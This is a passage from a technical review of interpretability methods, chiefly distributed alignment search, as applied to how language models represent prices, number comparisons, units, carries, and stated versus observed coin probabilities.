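Here p is the probability that the network assigns to y* after the swap. The training program computes how a small change in Q would affect this loss through the frozen layers above the site, then adjusts Q to reduce the loss. Throughout training, the columns of Q stay at length one and at right angles to each other.

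A single base-source pair is not enough to identify the direction. In the two-neuron example, swapping along (2, −1)/√5 also gives a probability of 0.73, because this direction points from the base to the source, so the swap copies the whole source state. A second source, (3, 3), also has a 0.73 chance of heads but distinguishes the two directions. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 again gives (2, 4) and the right probability, while swapping along (2, −1)/√5 gives (2.6, 2.2) and a probability of 0.45.

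Using varied source prompts seems to matter more than pairing them carefully with base prompts. Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured both effects in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, using multiple-choice questions and one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the accuracy of the learned subspace by at most 1.3 percentage points. Taking the sources from the small set of base prompts, instead of a separate set, lowered it by 5.6 points.

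The standard loss has a drawback for work on probabilities, because it rewards certainty about a single answer. Suppose we give the two-neuron network the target "heads". On the first pair, swapping neuron 1 has a loss of −ln 0.95 = 0.05, while the correct direction has a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The training would favour the swap that overshoots. A target distribution, like the one Baldelli and colleagues used to retrain whole models, avoids this. If the causal model gives each outcome y a probability p*(y), the loss for a pair becomes

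−Σ p*(y) ln p(y | base, h').

The choice of target also affects the results. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on four-option science questions, using as the target either the network's full distribution over the options or only its top choice. They then measured how far the base's distribution after a swap was from the source's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 0.020 with the full distribution and 0.117 with the top choice. These distributions reflect the network's confidence in its answers, not probabilities stated in a prompt, but a search for a stated probability would also need a full distribution as its target.

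### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for a learned subspace is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the causal model's prediction.

The test should use new pairs, because a subspace can fit peculiarities of its training prompts. Using facts about cities, people and other entities, Huang and colleagues held out a quarter of the entities in one test and a quarter of the prompt templates in another. For the marbles, this would mean testing on both new counts and new wordings.

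An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the answer should stay the same for half of the pairs, a swap that does nothing scores 50%. Muratore and Mathis therefore also swapped a random subspace of the same size. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the random subspace scored 33%, so a learned subspace that scored 40% would be only 7 percentage points better.

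IIA also doesn't measure the size of a change. In the two-neuron example, intervening on either the correct direction or neuron 1 changes the network's preferred answer from tails to heads, so both count as successes. But the log odds should rise from −1 to +1, and intervening on neuron 1 raises them to +3. A test on stated probabilities therefore has to compare logit gaps or whole distributions.

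The network's errors cause another difficulty. Mueller and colleagues discard every pair in which the network answers either prompt incorrectly, to study how it succeeds. A similar filter would discard most of the marble prompts, since few networks come close to the right probabilities. The causal model would therefore have to predict the errors too, which it could do with, for example, a rule that turns any chance above 50% into near certainty. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that IIA can reach 100% for a network that makes mistakes if the causal model explains them.

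### Choosing the site and the number of directions

DAS searches for directions within one site, so the experimenter has to choose the layer and token position. *PLOT* (2026) describes this as a major drawback of the method and proposes a way to narrow down the sites first. A network with 32 layers and a prompt of 40 tokens has 1,280 possible sites. Trying five values of k at each one would take 6,400 training runs.

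Researchers usually search only part of this grid. Mueller and colleagues tried a few hand-picked positions at each layer, and Trinley and colleagues tried every second layer. The best result of a large search is likely to be partly luck, so the selected subspace needs a final test on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

The sites where DAS succeeds are also informative. If it finds a subspace for the chance of white at the second count but not at the last position, this would suggest that the model fails to route that information to the last position. Success at the last position in a late layer is weaker evidence, because the network may already have settled on an answer, which a swap can simply copy. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the best layer and changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the source's label in 100% of cases.

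If k is too small, the swapped directions may leave out part of the variable, but too many directions bring in other information from the source. Huang and colleagues measured both effects with prompts about cities. Suppose the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo. Swapping a subspace for the continent should change the network's answer for Paris's continent to Asia but leave its answer for the language as French. Larger subspaces generally made the intended change more often, but also disturbed more of the other facts.

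Huang and colleagues addressed this trade-off in training by adding a second term to the loss that penalises changes to the other facts. Their overall score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the others stayed the same. It rose from 56.5% to 60.1% on unseen entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen prompt templates. A subspace for a stated probability should meet a similar standard. If the source is about shirts and the base is about marbles, the swap should change the probability but not the information about marbles.

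*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses one direction per variable, the smallest possible subspace. One direction may also be enough for a probability, since it is a single number, but a network may store it across several directions.

Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to learn k during training. In principle, plain DAS would need 1,024 separate runs to try every k for a hidden state with 1,024 entries. Boundless DAS goes back to the full rotation R and replaces the sharp cut after the first k coordinates with a gradual one. For a single variable that starts at the first coordinate, the share of coordinate i that comes from the source is approximately

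mᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp((i − b)/β)).

The boundary b is a number that gradient descent can adjust along with R, and β controls how gradual the cut is. The swapped state is

h' = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source],

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. If b = 10 and β = 2, coordinate 8 takes 73% of its value from the source, and coordinate 12 takes 27%. Lowering β during training makes the cut sharper, until coordinates below the boundary come entirely from the source and those above it entirely from the base. The final test rounds every share to 0 or 1.

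Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a price-comparison task. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the hidden state, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. In unsuccessful runs, the boundary shrank to zero.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on small three-layer networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The networks answered every test question correctly.

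The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for these variables with an IIA of 100%, where chance is about 50%. Even the smallest subspaces reached 88%. Swapping groups of neighbouring neurons gave 60% at best. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest match that used whole neurons, the IIA was 73%.

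In the second layer, the same search scored at most 57% for this network. The network may have combined the two comparisons by then, so that the separate variables no longer existed. The result also depended on the causal model. A causal model with one variable for the identity of the first object scored only about 50% in every layer, although it also answers every ordinary question correctly.

The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The people are not playing instruments" implies that they are not playing sitars, but not the reverse. The causal model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether one key word implies the other, as "sitar" implies "instrument". In layer 9, the IIA ranged from 96% to 100%, depending on the size of the subspaces. The closest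 match using whole neurons scored 51%.

Geiger and colleagues ran a second search inside the subspace they had found for the relation between the two words. It split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace therefore stored the two words side by side, although it had looked like a variable for whether one word implies the other. The corresponding check on the comparison networks gave only 51%, so those networks did seem to store whether the objects matched.

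This check matters for the marbles because a subspace that seems to hold the 66% chance of white might instead hold the counts 51 and 98, with later layers computing the chance from them. Either kind of subspace could pass the same swap test, but if it holds the counts, the model computes the chance later in the network.

The scores in these experiments are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three training runs and were measured on the pairs used for training. As a check, Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA in a large network therefore needs to be compared with the IIA of a similar untrained network.

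### How DAS compares with other methods

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest replaces the whole hidden state. The second learns a mask that selects individual neurons. The other two convert the state into different features and then learn a mask over those. One uses principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent each state with a few active features.

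The table shows the average IIA over all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions about colours given in the prompt or about science. The third is for the carry in two-digit addition, and the last is for the continent of a city.

| Method | Position (colours) | Position (science) | Carry | Continent |
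|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole state | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS has the highest score in every column, though its lead is small for the science questions. Mueller and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the causal model to learn its directions. The others can only select from existing features.

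One task in the benchmark scores predictions of the logit gap instead of the answer, which is closer to what a test on stated probabilities requires. GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The causal model predicts the logit gap between the two names from two variables, the repeated name and its position. DAS had the lowest squared errors, at 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.33 and 2.22 for the best alternatives. On this evidence, DAS has a smaller advantage in predicting the size of a change than in predicting the answer.

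The results are weakest for the carry variable, the one closest to the arithmetic in the marble task. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged only 31%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. The models probably differ partly because Llama treats a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits. But the networks may also add without any carry variable, or store the carry in a form that no linear subspace can capture. If DAS failed to find a stated probability, the result would be ambiguous in the same way.

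Researchers have tried to address the last possibility by adding non-linear steps to DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe two such methods, tested on the same benchmark. For a city's country, both raised Llama's average from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the simpler method scored 53%, slightly below plain DAS, and the other has no result. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method can find a variable that the network doesn't contain, so these gains need further checks.

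Muratore and Mathis's method reads the target probabilities from the network itself instead of running a causal model to predict the answers. It needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. With the same data and amount of training, it performed about as well as DAS, but worse on facts about cities.

They also trained a small controller to edit the subspace without a source prompt. It could target any distribution over the four options of a multiple-choice question, such as an even split between two of them. In Gemma-2-2B, the average total variation distance between the resulting probabilities and the target was 0.10, compared with 0.44 without an edit. At least on this task, the layers above the edit can produce a wide range of intermediate probabilities when the hidden state contains the right information.

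## Prices and quantities: tracing a number from the prompt to the answer

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS in 2023 with a price task. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, and "no" otherwise. They had also tried maths, logic and code tasks on several open models of the time, but the models mostly failed at them. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly when the range was between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide.

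A network could combine the price and the two bounds in several ways. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that all answer every question correctly, and searched the network for each model's variables. The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each model, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Causal model | Variables it computes on the way | Best IIA | Random rotation |
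|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Whole range | The two bounds as one variable | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the base prompt asks about a price of 1.50 dollars and a range of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source prompt asks about 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer to both is "no", but only the source price is above its lower bound. If we copy just this fact from the source run into the base run, 1.50 counts as above the lower bound. It is also below the base's upper bound, so the answer should become "yes". If we instead swap the midpoint or the whole range, the answer should stay "no", because 1.50 is also too low for the source's range.

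The results clearly favour the two causal models that check the price against the bounds. The one with a variable only for the lower-bound check scores slightly higher, but this doesn't mean that Alpaca ignores the upper bound. That model also uses the upper bound, but doesn't specify how the network checks it. The other model may also score lower because finding two variables at once is harder.

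Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The scores for both bound-checking models were high around layer 10 at a token just after the price and in later layers at the last token, but lower at the four tokens in between. This fits a simple explanation in which the network compares the price with the bounds soon after reading it, and attention later carries the result to the last token.

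However, the experiment can't show whether the network represents only the yes/no outcome. Suppose the subspace held the distance between the price and the lower bound, such as +6.00 dollars in the source above. The correct answer depends only on whether this distance is positive, so swapping the distance should give the same answer as swapping a yes/no variable for every pair.

### Changed prompts

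To see whether a subspace worked on other prompts, Wu and colleagues trained one on a fixed range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each. In two other tests, they put unrelated sentences before the instruction or replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". The IIA of the subspaces for both bounds fell from 86% to 83% in each test.

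On questions that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, the best IIA was 71%, and the pattern of scores across layers and tokens was similar to the original (correlation 0.84). Alpaca therefore seems to use much the same variables when it makes mistakes. This is encouraging for work on stated probabilities, where most answers are wrong.

The changed prompts also revealed a false positive. Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The IIA reached 69% at some tokens, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but it fell to zero on the changed prompts.

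### From two magnitudes to one comparison

To find out whether a network keeps the numbers or only the result of comparing them, we have to trace both through its layers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) does this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that missed the 70/30 target by 30 percentage points, using prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" for the model to complete.

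In the hidden state after layer 13, at the position of the first number, DAS found a single direction that controls the comparison. The hidden state's component along this direction rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. Swapping this component changed the answer as predicted in 94% of new pairs. In layer 14, one attention head copies this information to the position of the second number. The residual stream there holds both magnitudes along two almost perpendicular directions, so later layers could compute a difference or a ratio from them.

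In this task, the model compares two numbers. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of layers 14 and 15 that carry out much of this comparison. Some of the layer 14 neurons compare the numbers only within a limited range, and the layer 15 neurons combine the results. After layer 15, a single direction represents which number is larger as a yes/no value.

The yes/no value refers to a position in the prompt. When Hindupur and colleagues copied the first number's direction from a prompt with 99 and 61 into a prompt with 12 and 61, the model answered 12. The swap made the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then looked up the number in that position. A similar mechanism for marbles would store "the second colour" rather than "white".

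DAS can also confuse a number with the result of a comparison. When Hindupur and colleagues trained it to find the second number after layer 13, the direction it found partly encoded which number was larger. This can happen because the training rewards any direction that changes the answer correctly. They instead used the direction along which the hidden states varied most. A subspace that DAS has learned for a count of marbles would need to be checked for this confusion by plotting its content against the count, separately for bags where that colour is ahead and bags where it is behind.

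Information about the ratio may remain in the network even if the comparison no longer needs it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes at the last token could predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. Other probes identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of pairs, but the models' answers were right in only 50% to 70%. Mistral-7B almost always named the second number as the larger, though a probe on its hidden states was right 96% of the time.

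As Yuchi and colleagues point out, their probes don't show whether the models use this information. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), swapping the content of a magnitude direction at layer 5 moved the model's probability by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as swapping a random direction did. Late layers also represented magnitude in an orderly way, but changing that representation had no effect on the comparison. A probe that reads the ratio of two marble counts from a late layer would therefore be weak evidence that the ratio affects the colour.

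### Comparing quantities with units

With units, the larger number no longer always belongs to the larger quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

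M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) = N + U,

where the logarithms are to base 10. N is the difference due to the numbers and U the difference due to the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, N is 1.96 and U is −2, so M is −0.04 and the second quantity is slightly larger.

The models were almost always right when one quantity was at least ten times the other. In one test, accuracy fell to between 75% and 79% when the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. To find out what drives the errors, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred the first quantity and predicted this preference with linear formulas. For metric lengths, M explained 69% of the variation across all pairs, but only 2% among the close ones. The signs of N and U alone, which show which number and which unit are larger, explained 82% across all pairs and 76% among the close ones.

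M varies little among close pairs, so a linear formula can't predict much from it. When a small neural network replaced the linear formula, M explained 36% of the variation among close pairs, and N and U together explained 74%. The cues still explain much more than M, but the gap is smaller than in the linear comparison.

Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to look for N and U in the hidden states. Each swap took N from one source prompt and U from another. Suppose N comes from "500 cm or 2 m", where it is log 250 = 2.40, and U comes from "3 mm or 4 cm", where it is −1. The sum is +1.40, so the model should choose the first quantity in the base prompt. If we switch the two sources, N becomes −0.12 and U becomes −2, so the model should choose the second.

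Each cue had a subspace of 512 dimensions. The hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Base have 2,560 dimensions, so the two subspaces together took up 40% of the space. The effects were strongest at the last token of the second unit. Sasaki and colleagues give results from three training runs for four layers. In those layers, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at that token was between 88% and 96%, compared with 50% by chance.

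They also tested rival sets of variables on the same pairs of base prompts and target answers. The table gives the average IIA over layers 18, 20 and 22.

| Variables swapped | IIA |
|---|---|
| Difference between the numbers, difference between the units | 89.1% |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Difference between the numbers, each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each number and each unit separately | 77.7% |

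The first set still scored higher when Sasaki and colleagues changed the prompt, the unit system and the model. It also scored higher at every total size from 256 to 2,048 dimensions, so the ranking doesn't depend on using such a large part of the hidden state. Random subspaces scored about 50%.

The study always swapped both cues together, so it didn't measure each one's effect separately. But in one check, Sasaki and colleagues kept the two learned subspaces and exchanged their sources, so that the number subspace received its content from the unit source and vice versa. The IIA fell to about 50%, so the two subspaces aren't interchangeable.

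The two cues scored eight to eleven points higher than the rival sets, but the rival sets also scored well above chance. Sasaki and colleagues therefore don't rule out that the models also convert the quantities to a common scale.

These swaps provide more evidence about size than those in the price experiment. An N of 2.40 outweighs a U of −1, but an N of 0.40 doesn't, so a subspace that held only the sign of N would fail on some pairs. The high IIA suggests that the number subspace contains at least a rough measure of how much larger one number is than the other. That measure could still be very rough, since many pairs aren't close enough to require precision.

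### A carry that DAS could not isolate

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in additions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct worked out in writing. For example, if the carry into the tens column in 2,347 + 1,628 = 3,975 is replaced with the value from a sum that has no carry there, only the tens digit should change, giving 3,965.

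Dalton trained Boundless DAS, the version that learns the size of the subspace, on 1,024 such pairs. One search used the model after its first stage of post-training, and another after its last. The best site in both searches was at layer 7, just before the model worked out the affected column. The learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of the 4,096 dimensions, slightly over half.

On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the first model and eight times in the second. In the first model, it left all the other digits unchanged in only 62.5% of cases. Yet simple probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry with 71% and 74% accuracy in the two models, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

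Even a successful swap of this size would have said little about where the carry is. For a random subspace with k of the d dimensions, the average result of a swap is

h' = h_base + (k/d)(h_source − h_base).

Swapping a random 2,137 of the 4,096 dimensions moves everything in the hidden state about 52% of the way to the source on average. A trained subspace of this size could contain the one direction that matters along with more than 2,000 irrelevant ones, so we would learn only that the carry is somewhere in half of the hidden state. By contrast, Hindupur and colleagues found a single direction for the first number in a hidden state of 3,584 dimensions.

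Large subspaces also make it easier to fit the training pairs by accident. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers, which is 4,095 for a single direction here but about 4.2 million for 2,137 dimensions. Even a single direction can overfit. When Hindupur and colleagues trained one on only 16 examples, the IIA was 100% on those examples and 69% on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead.

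Olmo may still have a carry variable despite this failure. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several positions or stored non-linearly, or that the search used the wrong sites. The written working may also matter, because the model can reread the carry from its own text after the swap. DAS did better on the carry in the tests by Mueller and colleagues, where the numbers had at most two digits and Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer directly.

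### Ratio, difference or comparison

None of these experiments gave the model a probability, but a bag of marbles poses a similar problem, because the prompt gives two counts and the answer depends on how they compare. For w white and p purple marbles, the correct logit gap is

ln(w / p) = ln w − ln p.

A network that represents the logarithm of each count can therefore subtract instead of dividing, and then only has to pass the difference on at the right scale. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents two numbers in roughly this form when it computes their maximum, but then reduces them to a yes/no value. If it treats marble counts the same way, the size of the ratio is lost before it can affect which colour the model picks. This would be a computation failure, and could explain why some models always pick the colour with the larger count.

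A subspace that affects the colour could hold the ratio of the counts, the difference between them, or only which is larger. Suppose the base bag has 20 purple and 30 white marbles, and the source bag has 10 purple and 30 white. The table shows the predicted chance of white after a swap under each possibility, if the rest of the network is calibrated.

| What the subspace holds | Value in the source | Predicted chance of white |
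|---|---|---|
| Ratio of white to purple | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| White count minus purple count | 20 | 70% |
| Which colour is more common | White | 60% |

If the subspace holds the difference, the total of 50 still comes from the base. A difference of 20 then implies 35 white marbles and 15 purple, or 70% white. If the subspace holds only which color is more common, the answer doesn't change, because white is more common in both bags.

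White is the more likely colour in every row, so all three possibilities would count as correct if we scored only which colour is more likely. A source bag with more purple marbles wouldn't help, because the prediction would then be purple under all three. We could distinguish them by their logit gaps, most clearly for pairs in which the same colour is more common in both bags.

Even an unchanged gap would not rule out a readout failure, where the subspace encodes the ratio but the later layers use only which colour has the larger share.

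## Coin bias: being told a rate versus seeing the tosses

A prompt can state a coin's bias as a number or list past tosses from which the model can infer it. Many models follow the tosses more closely than the number. The experiments below did not use DAS, but they are relevant to deciding where to search with DAS and how to check the results.

The Berkeley paper *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* measured the probability that models gave to heads after each of 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models favoured heads. The paper then tested a stated bias by adding the sentence "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The base models still gave heads about 60–80%, whatever the stated number was. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially at 0% and 100%, where always choosing the likelier side is correct. In one family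 of base models, increasing the size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made little difference.

Listing tosses worked better than stating the rate. Three tosses were enough to bring the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, but even 100 didn't make them match it exactly.

To see how the models weigh old tosses against new ones, the researchers switched the coin from 75% to 25% heads after 50 tosses. They fitted each model's predictions with a running count of heads and tails. With each toss, both counts are multiplied by γ, then the side that came up gains one. The predicted chance of heads is its share of the total. If γ = 1, all tosses count equally. If γ is lower, older tosses count less, and the total can't exceed about 1/(1 − γ). The best fit for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was γ = 0.88, which limits the total to about eight tosses. For the instruction-tuned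 version it was 0.47, so the latest toss alone makes up about half of the estimate. In Mistral-7B, post-training had the opposite effect, raising γ from 0.69 to 0.91.

The contrast between being told a rate and seeing the tosses is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which missed Jang and colleagues' stated 70/30 split by 30 points. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave the same model records of 256 zeros and ones and read its probabilities for the next symbol. After they mixed 1% of an even split into these probabilities to keep them away from zero, the model missed the ideal prediction by only about 4 points on average. Its output layers can therefore express intermediate probabilities, at least in this format.

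Seeing the tosses doesn't always lead to good calibration, though. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 tosses to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The predictions moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The prompt's wording, "Predict the next flip", may have encouraged the larger models to make a best guess.

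People also choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses the same distinction to compare 20 language models on risky choices.

### Six ways to set a belief

*Same Answer, Different Future* covers nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The researchers set each model's belief about a coin in up to six ways.

| Method | What the model receives |
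|---|---|
| Record | 8 to 64 tosses in order |
| Summary | The counts from such a record, e.g. 48 heads and 16 tails |
| Told rate | A source's estimate, e.g. 0.75, with the source's past accuracy (95% or 55%) |
| Instruction | A request to assume a probability, e.g. 0.75 |
| Steering | A direction added to the hidden states at the end of a record |
| Transplant | Hidden states copied from the end of a 64-toss record to the end of an 8-toss record |

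They used two readouts of the resulting belief: the next-token probability of heads after "Next outcome:", and a written estimate, usually of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. They then fitted a straight line to see how much each readout changed with the proportion of heads that the prompt conveyed. A slope of 1 means that the readout changes by the same amount as the proportion, and a slope of 0 means that it does not change with the proportion.

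| Model | Readout | Slope for 64 tosses | Slope for a told rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Next outcome | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written estimate | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Next outcome | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Written estimate | 0.20 | 0.99 |

If the proportion of heads in a record of tosses rises from 25% to 75%, Llama's probability of heads on the next toss rises by 37 percentage points. If the prompt states the rate instead, the same increase raises the probability by only half a percentage point, even though Llama's written estimate follows the stated rate almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, but more weakly. Similarly, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models usually answered direct questions about coins correctly, but their text completions often favoured an unlikely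 outcome.

The question was part of the reason the record had so little effect on Llama's written estimate. When the researchers asked for the percentage chance of heads on the next toss instead, the slope for 64 tosses rose from 0.02 to 0.43. Qwen3-8B did much better after counting the heads in writing, with a slope of 0.96. The larger Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.97 without writing anything down, although it counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked.

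### Why the next outcome may ignore the number

When the prompt states the rate, the network only has to turn 0.75 into a logit gap of about 1.1. Llama's results therefore fit either a failure to carry the rate to the position after "Next outcome:" or a failure to read it out there. Llama's written estimate comes from a different run, so it doesn't help distinguish these two failures.

A test on Qwen3-8B suggests that the failure to follow a stated probability depends on the request. When the model was told to assume a certain probability, its next outcome followed that probability with a slope of only 0.10. When it first wrote 16 simulated tosses, their share of heads followed the stated probability with a slope of 0.64, and the next outcome followed it with a slope of 0.93. Qwen3-8B can thus produce outcomes that match a stated probability, but doesn't do so after "Next outcome:" alone.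 Simulating tosses didn't help Llama in the same way, since its simulated tosses didn't follow the stated probability either.

Llama's slope of 0.01 has other possible explanations. The "Next outcome:" line was part of the user's message, so the model was continuing a document without being asked for a draw. When the prompt asked for H or T, Llama's answer followed an instructed probability with a slope of about 0.5. Telling the model a rate is also weaker than giving it an instruction, because the model may repeat a source's number without using it as its own estimate. A test on stated probabilities should therefore give the chance as a fact.

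A competition failure could also produce a slope near zero. Suppose the told rate correctly contributes −1.1 or +1.1 to the logit gap, but a preference for "H" adds 6. The probability of heads is then 99.3% when the told rate is 25% and 99.9% when it is 75%. The slope is only 0.01, even though the logit gap still rises by the correct 2.2. There is no direct evidence that this happens in Llama, but the larger Qwen3-32B has a strong preference for heads. In one version of the prompt, its probability of heads on the next toss stayed between 87% and 99%, whatever tosses the record contained.

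The slope of 0.74 for records may partly reflect copying. A model can continue a list of mostly H's with another H without representing the coin's bias. To check this, the researchers added four example tosses to a told rate, in proportions that contradicted it. Llama followed the examples with a slope of 0.11. Copying from a few tosses therefore can't explain its response to a full record, but copying from a longer list still could.

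Post-training is one plausible reason for a model to keep a probability without using it. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, studied this in small networks whose correct beliefs are known exactly. They fine-tuned the networks on example answers that didn't depend on some of the information from pretraining. Probes still recovered that information at 98% of the original level, but its effect on the networks' decisions fell to 15%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model preserved both the information and its effect. The networks inferred their beliefs from sequences, whereas a prompt can state a probability directly, so the result shows only that the same failure is possible for a stated probability.

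### The weight of a belief

Two models can give the same chance of heads and still react differently to the next toss. An ideal observer who initially considers every bias equally likely, and has seen k heads in n tosses, predicts heads with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 50% after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. Another head raises the first prediction to 60%, but the second only to 51%. Samanta and colleagues note that a single next-toss probability doesn't reveal the full belief about the coin.

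*Same Answer, Different Future* therefore separates the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new tosses that the prediction is worth. To measure the weight, the researchers append m new tosses and fit

p_after = c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the old proportion of heads and κ is the proportion in the new tosses. The slope a measures how much the old belief still matters, and S measures the effect of the new tosses. The weight is

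w = m · a/S.

We can check this for an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. The table gives the predicted chance of heads after all 80.

| Old tosses | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 | 21/82 = 25.6% | 29/82 = 35.4% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 53/82 = 64.6% | 61/82 = 74.4% |

Raising the old proportion by 50 points raises the prediction by 39 points, so a = 64/82, or 0.78. Raising the new proportion by 50 points raises it by 9.8 points, so S = 16/82, or 0.195. The weight w is 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, the number of old tosses. If a model's answers moved only half as far in response to either change, a and S would both halve and w would stay the same.

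### Records, summaries and written counts

For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence, and both have a weight of 64. The table shows the weight each had in five of the nine models, measured with two questions that ask for a written estimate.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
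| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depends heavily on the form of the evidence and on the question. Qwen3-32B gives a summary five times the weight of the record when asked about the next 100 tosses, but slightly less weight than the record when asked about the next one. The weights in larger models are no closer to 64. In the three smallest models, the weight of a summary also hardly depends on the stated count, changing by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5 when the count rises from 8 to 64.

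Llama's response to new tosses also depended on their layout. When 16 new tosses followed a record of 64 on a separate line, Llama's next-outcome probability responded to them with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. When the same tosses were on the record's line, the slope was zero.

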